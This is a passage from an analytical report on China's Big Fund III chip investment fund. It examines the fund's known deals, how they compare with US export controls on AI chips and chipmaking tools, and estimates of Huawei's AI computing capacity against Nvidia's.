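The known Big Fund stakes in China's two main memory makers belong to Big Fund III's predecessors, although Big Fund III is often assumed to own part of both companies. TrendForce reports that Big Fund II directly holds about 8.73% of CXMT, the country's largest DRAM maker, and that Big Fund I and Big Fund II hold 11.97% and 11.38% of YMTC. CXMT's draft prospectus (2025) lists Big Fund II among its defined names, but not Big Fund III. The large stake in SMIC itself that made news in June 2026 also belongs to a predecessor, Big Fund I.

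Big Fund III's known deals include no stake in a maker of lithography machines or an EDA company. Bloomberg named two obvious candidates, Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment for lithography and Empyrean for EDA. Big Fund I had invested in Empyrean, according to TrendForce. The closest known deal to lithography, reported by DQ India, is an investment in a company connected with lithographic materials rather than the machines themselves.

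### Do the deals match the claims?

Of the priorities Bloomberg's sources described, mergers have the clearest support in the fund's known deals. The AMEC share sale accompanied an acquisition, and Shenyang Zhengxin exists to own an acquired company. In almost two years of operation, the fund has made no publicly known deal in lithography machines or EDA, the priorities that attracted the most attention. The sources could still be right, because few Chinese companies work in either field and a fund supporting a sensitive lithography project has good reason to keep quiet about it.

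The fund has focused on equipment by number of deals, since TrendForce calls this its most active area, but far more of the known money has gone to foundries. The two equipment deals with known amounts total ¥1.25 billion, against about ¥17 billion for the two foundries. The gap is partly because factories cost more, as with Big Fund II, and partly because figures for smaller deals are missing. Even so, the third phase has continued to fund factories rather than leaving them to the first two.

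Huaxin Securities' prediction was partly right. The fund has backed AI chip designers. It has made no known direct investment in an HBM maker, though its investment in bonding machines may help Chinese companies make HBM. Neither Huaxin nor Bloomberg's sources predicted that the fund would pledge ¥60 billion, more than a sixth of its registered capital, to a separate fund for AI companies.

Big Fund III has made the least progress so far on its official aim of drawing in outside money. Local and central state bodies supplied much of the other money in the SMIC South, AMEC and Hua Hong deals, and the AI fund has almost no other investor. Private companies such as Tencent did invest in DeepSeek alongside the AI fund, but DeepSeek hardly needed the state's help to attract them.

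### How much of the ¥344 billion is visible?

The amounts in the table add up to about ¥24 billion, or 7% of the registered capital. Foundries account for roughly 71% of the ¥24 billion, close to CSC Financial's estimate of 75% for Big Fund II. SMIC South alone accounts for more than half of it, so one more large deal could change these proportions considerably.

The true total is almost certainly higher. Listed companies must announce important share sales, but a private company can take the fund's money without publishing the price. Often the only public record is the company register, which lists the fund as a shareholder and gives its registered capital, not the amount it paid. At SMIC South, where both figures are public, only US$843 million of Big Fund III's US$1.832 billion counts as registered capital. An estimate from the register would have missed more than half of the investment.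 The Hua Hong figure comes from the register and could be too low for the same reason.

On 19 October 2026 Wei Wei, head of MIIT's science and technology department, told a press conference that the AI fund had invested in a number of high-quality projects. Wei did not name them or give a total, according to 战投观察.

The ¥24 billion is also a total of commitments, some of which may not have been paid yet. Big Fund III has until 31 December 2026 to pay SMIC South the last US$1.1 billion it owes.

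## Can the fund offset US export controls?

The controls deny Chinese companies the best AI chips and many of the machines and parts they need to make their own. Big Fund III can help most where a Chinese supplier already has a working product but lacks orders or cash. It can help much less with lithography, where Chinese companies mainly lack knowledge.

### What the controls deny China

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022 and has changed the limits several times. In January 2026 it began to consider, case by case, applications to sell the H200, a powerful but older Nvidia processor, according to Ya Libnan's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report. Nvidia sold US$2.4 billion of licensed chips from that generation to China in the quarter to 25 October, then stopped shipping them. Colette Kress, its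 interim chief executive at the time, gave no reason. Beijing may also be an obstacle, since it has been blocking Nvidia imports and pressing companies to buy Chinese chips, according to Michael Parekh's *China’s Growing US Tech Eclipse, Huawei at the Lead* (2026), a newsletter that cites the New York Times.

Nvidia's most advanced chips remain banned from export to China. Chinese companies could still rent them in foreign data centres, but the US Commerce Department restricted this on 16 November. Foreign data centres that serve Chinese companies must now identify their users, and chip sales to Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries face extra licensing requirements, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026).

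In December 2024 the United States extended the controls to HBM. Before the rule took effect, Chinese firms stockpiled more than 10 million foreign HBM stacks, enough for one to two million of Huawei's AI chips. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing capacity, expects that stockpile to run out in 2026.

The controls on chipmaking tools also date from October 2022. They are far from a complete ban. China spent US$49.3 billion on chip equipment in 2025, more than any other country, according to SEMI (2026). But it has no access to ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines. US senators have proposed forcing the Netherlands and Japan to match the American limits on sales to Chinese chipmakers, which suggests those countries' rules are looser.

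In May 2025 the Commerce Department imposed a broad restriction on EDA software, telling the main suppliers, including Cadence and Synopsys, that they needed licences to sell to China. The companies announced in early July that the department had withdrawn the requirement. Chinese chip designers still have reason to want a domestic alternative, because Washington could bring the rule back.

Changes in US policy can matter more than anything the fund does. The Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank that wants to keep the controls, says that if the United States exported three million H200 chips to China in 2026, China would gain more AI computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029.

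### The scale of the money

Big Fund III's entire registered capital is slightly less than SEMI's figure for chip equipment sales in China in 2025, which includes machines for foreign-owned factories.

ASML, the company that China most needs to replace, spent €4.7 billion on research and development in 2025, or about US$5.3 billion at that year's average exchange rate, according to its *Q4 2025 and full-year financial results* (2026). If Big Fund III's shareholders paid in equal instalments over ten years, the fund would receive less than that each year for China's whole chip industry.

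| Item | US$ billion |
|---|---|
| China's spending on chip equipment, 2025 | 49.3 |
| Big Fund III's registered capital | 47.5 |
| ASML's research and development, 2025 | about 5.3 |
| One tenth of Big Fund III's registered capital | 4.8 |
| Big Fund III's two known foundry deals | 2.5 |
| Its two equipment deals with known prices | 0.2 |

The comparison with ASML is crude. Chinese engineers cost less than Dutch ones, and reproducing an existing machine should be cheaper than inventing it. But ASML's budget leaves out much of the research its suppliers pay for, including work on the mirrors and lasers inside its machines.

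### Factories that order Chinese tools

The fund could help Chinese toolmakers by giving money to their customers. A foundry with new capital can buy more machines, and may order some of them from Chinese companies. The supplier earns revenue and learns how its machine performs in a working factory, which is hard to find out in a laboratory.

There is little direct evidence that Big Fund III's money has worked this way. The stated aim of the SMIC South deal was to reduce debt. The fund has no director on SMIC South's board, so it has little formal power over which machines the company buys. Big Fund III's two known foundry deals together equal about 5% of one year's equipment spending in China.

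Money doesn't seem to be the main limit on China's ability to offset the controls, because its chipmakers already buy more equipment than any other country's. Chinese toolmakers have mainly lacked willing customers, and the controls help them find some, as Linghao Bao of Trivium China argued. But where a foundry can still legally buy foreign machines, the fund's money may just pay for more imports.

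Lizzi Lee, a fellow at the Asia Society Policy Institute, warned in The Diplomat's *China's Big Fund 3.0* (2024) that extra Chinese capacity in older chips could lead to oversupply and push down prices. That would hurt foreign competitors, but also the foundries in which the fund owns shares.

### Research at the toolmakers

The case for funding toolmakers directly is strongest in etching and deposition (laying down thin films), where Chinese companies already sell machines. Big Fund III has invested in two of the leading companies, AMEC and a subsidiary of Piotech. A toolmaker with a working product and paying customers can use extra money to improve its product fairly predictably.

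Even in etching, the gap between Chinese and foreign firms is large. *Semiconductors*, an overview by the German research institute MERICS covering events up to June 2025, puts Chinese firms' market share in etching at 11% and reports that their machines often cannot replace foreign ones. An etching machine has to remove one material without damaging the layer beneath, and a foundry tunes each step to a particular machine, so changing supplier can mean months of testing.

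Etching and deposition also help China get around its weakness in lithography. SMIC lacks extreme ultraviolet machines, so it prints its finest patterns with older ones that use deep ultraviolet light, which has a longer wavelength. It splits a dense pattern into several coarser ones and prints them in turn, with extra etching and deposition between them. This technique, called multipatterning, lets SMIC make chips that the controls were supposed to stop it from making, but each extra step takes time and can ruin the wafer.

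Multipatterning has not closed the gap in transistor density. Epoch AI estimates that SMIC's best process in mass production fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, compared with about 224 million for the process that Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) will use for Nvidia's Rubin chips. It expects TSMC to keep a roughly twofold lead through 2030 and doubts that China will produce its own advanced lithography machines before then.

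The fund's money would help China less with lithography than with etching. Air and glass absorb extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, so an EUV lithography machine has to work in a vacuum and steer the light with extremely smooth mirrors. Only a few companies can make some of these parts, and the export controls are meant to keep China from buying them. ASML shipped its first EUV prototypes in 2006, but chipmakers didn't begin volume production with the technology until around 2019. The fund can pay for more engineers and for several attempts at once, but it can't easily replace years of trial and error.

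The fund also faces pressure to earn a return. Caixin's *China’s ‘Big Fund III’ Has Record Capital but Faces Larger Hurdles* (2024) pointed to the conflict between investors who want profits and chip manufacturers that struggle to make them. Lithography research would worsen this conflict, since it could consume money for a decade before producing a marketable machine. The fund's 15-year term, which runs until May 2039, allows time for such research, but its bank shareholders may want returns sooner.

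### Mergers

Bloomberg's sources said the fund had instructions to encourage consolidation. The argument is that small toolmakers duplicate each other's research and have too few products. A factory needs many kinds of machine, so a supplier with one product has to persuade every foundry to test it separately. A larger company can offer several machines designed to work together.

AMEC's purchase of Hangzhou Zhonggui fits this argument because it added wafer polishing to a business known for etching. It is too early to see any effect on the companies' technology. Toolmakers can also broaden their range without mergers. MERICS notes that SiCarrier, a state-backed company with close ties to Huawei, showed 13 types of equipment at a Shanghai trade fair in March 2025.

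Money matters more for mergers than for lithography research, because the buyer has to pay the other company's owners. But merging two Chinese firms only pools the knowledge they already have. Buying a foreign company can bring in new knowledge, as the purchase of the Singapore parts maker Compart may have done. However, Western governments would be unlikely to let a Chinese state fund buy a company with the most sensitive technology, such as a key lithography supplier. Acquisitions can also go badly, as Tsinghua Unigroup's did.

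### Where China stands in late 2026

HBM is currently the tightest limit on China's AI chips. CXMT is increasing its HBM production quickly from a very low base. SemiAnalysis, a research firm whose estimates Epoch AI uses, expects CXMT's monthly HBM output to rise from 5,000 wafers at the end of 2025 to 30,000 a year later and 100,000 by the end of 2028. Chinese HBM is still about two generations behind the best.

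Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 AI chips in 2025 and will make 1.5 million in 2026, against 5.9 million for Nvidia. About half of Huawei's 2026 chips use a slower kind of memory instead of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and about a third depend on stockpiled or smuggled foreign HBM. Only about 240,000, or 16%, use Chinese-made HBM.

Huawei's chips are also much weaker than Nvidia's. To compare total computing power, Epoch AI converts each company's output into the equivalent number of Nvidia H100s, a chip that first shipped in 2022. On that measure, Huawei will produce 880,000 in 2026, less than 4% of Nvidia's 23 million. If Huawei relied only on Chinese HBM, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Measured by memory bandwidth, the speed at which chips can fetch data, it would still reach only about 3% in 2028.

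The Council on Foreign Relations is even more pessimistic about Huawei, arguing that a hundredfold increase in production by 2027 would still leave the company with less than half of Nvidia's output. This is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's estimate of 880,000 for Huawei in 2026, since a hundred times that figure is almost four times Nvidia's total for the year. The two sources are close only if the count is limited to chips that Huawei could make with Chinese HBM.

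Huawei shelved plans to sell its AI chips around the world because demand in China exceeded supply, Shilov (2026) reported in September in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*. Neither estimate therefore means that Huawei lacks customers.

The gap is visible in individual data centres too. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) studied a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia that is among the largest in China. They counted cooling units in satellite images to estimate how much power the servers could use, then used Huawei's sales figures to estimate which chips were inside. They estimated that the site was running about 113,000 Huawei chips, with the combined computing power of 81,000 H100s. That is about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The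 estimate is uncertain, with a 90% confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000 H100 equivalents, but even the top of that range would be only about 12% of Colossus 2's capacity.

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that the AI infrastructure already operating at the Horinger site cost US$6.4 billion, more than the average yearly instalment of Big Fund III's capital.

### What analysts expect

Most published opinions on Big Fund III date from 2024, before it had made any known investments. Bao, who was among the more optimistic analysts, told Lim that the industry "needs more money to fuel innovation" and that increasing the investment was "the right move".

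Lee thought success was "far from assured". She credited the earlier phases with some achievements, including SMIC's tripled revenue and doubled capacity, but wrote that experts generally agreed those phases had fallen short of the state's technological goals. She also saw corruption and poor investment choices as reasons for tighter oversight. The Strategist's *China strengthens state direction in latest semiconductor-industry push* (2024) described the third phase as a move towards more state control, partly because fraud and corruption had undermined the earlier model. More control might reduce theft, but it could also make managers reluctant to back the risky research China needs most.

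When Bloomberg reported in 2025 that the fund planned to shift its focus to lithography and EDA, the financial site GuruFocus similarly wrote that the shift followed "mixed results" from the first two phases.

The later forecasts are more precise, but they concern Chinese industry as a whole. Somala and Bye concluded in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (September 2026) that Huawei would improve substantially by 2030 but was unlikely to catch up, because the controls limit its most important ways of scaling. None of these analysts estimates how much difference Big Fund III itself has made. Zhang and Zheng's econometric study can't be used to measure the fund's effect, because its data end in 2019.

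### How much credit the fund deserves

China's progress in chips since 2024 can't simply be credited to Big Fund III, partly because of timing. The first building at Horinger was already running in June 2025, three months before the fund's first known deal. Most of the site's chips are Ascend 910Cs, and a teardown of that model found processors made by TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. Horinger is therefore poor evidence of what the fund has achieved, though it indicates how much computing power Huawei can assemble.

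Other investors have backed the progress in HBM. Big Fund II owns part of CXMT, while Big Fund III has no known stake in it. CXMT also sought ¥29.5 billion from a Shanghai stock market listing, more than all of Big Fund III's publicly known investments combined.

Many other investors also fund China's chip industry. In the Hua Hong factory in Wuxi, Big Fund III's sub-fund holds 15%, a Wuxi investment company holds 20% and a China Development Bank financing vehicle holds 14%, according to 每日经济新闻. *China tech bets its chips on a US$577 million fund* (Cao, 2026) reported that chip companies had set up a ¥3.91 billion fund of their own. A month later, the state insurer China Life was preparing a US$737 million chip fund, according to *Chinese state-owned firms set up chip funds for long-term innovation* (Feng, 2026). Huawei has invested in 97 companies through its investment arm, and the city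 of Beijing subsidises companies that buy Chinese AI processors.

With so much money available, some of the fund's companies would probably have raised money elsewhere. In AMEC's share sale, for example, the Shanghai state investors might have bought more if Big Fund III had not taken part. The fund's effect on AMEC is the difference between what the company does now and what it would have done with money from other investors, so the effect could be small even if AMEC does very well.

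The controls make this difference harder to measure. They pushed Chinese foundries towards domestic tools while the state was increasing its investment, so a rise in toolmakers' sales could come from either. A researcher could compare toolmakers that received the fund's money with similar ones that did not, since both groups face the same controls. But the fund has only a few known equipment deals, and the comparison would have the same selection problem as Zhang and Zheng's study.
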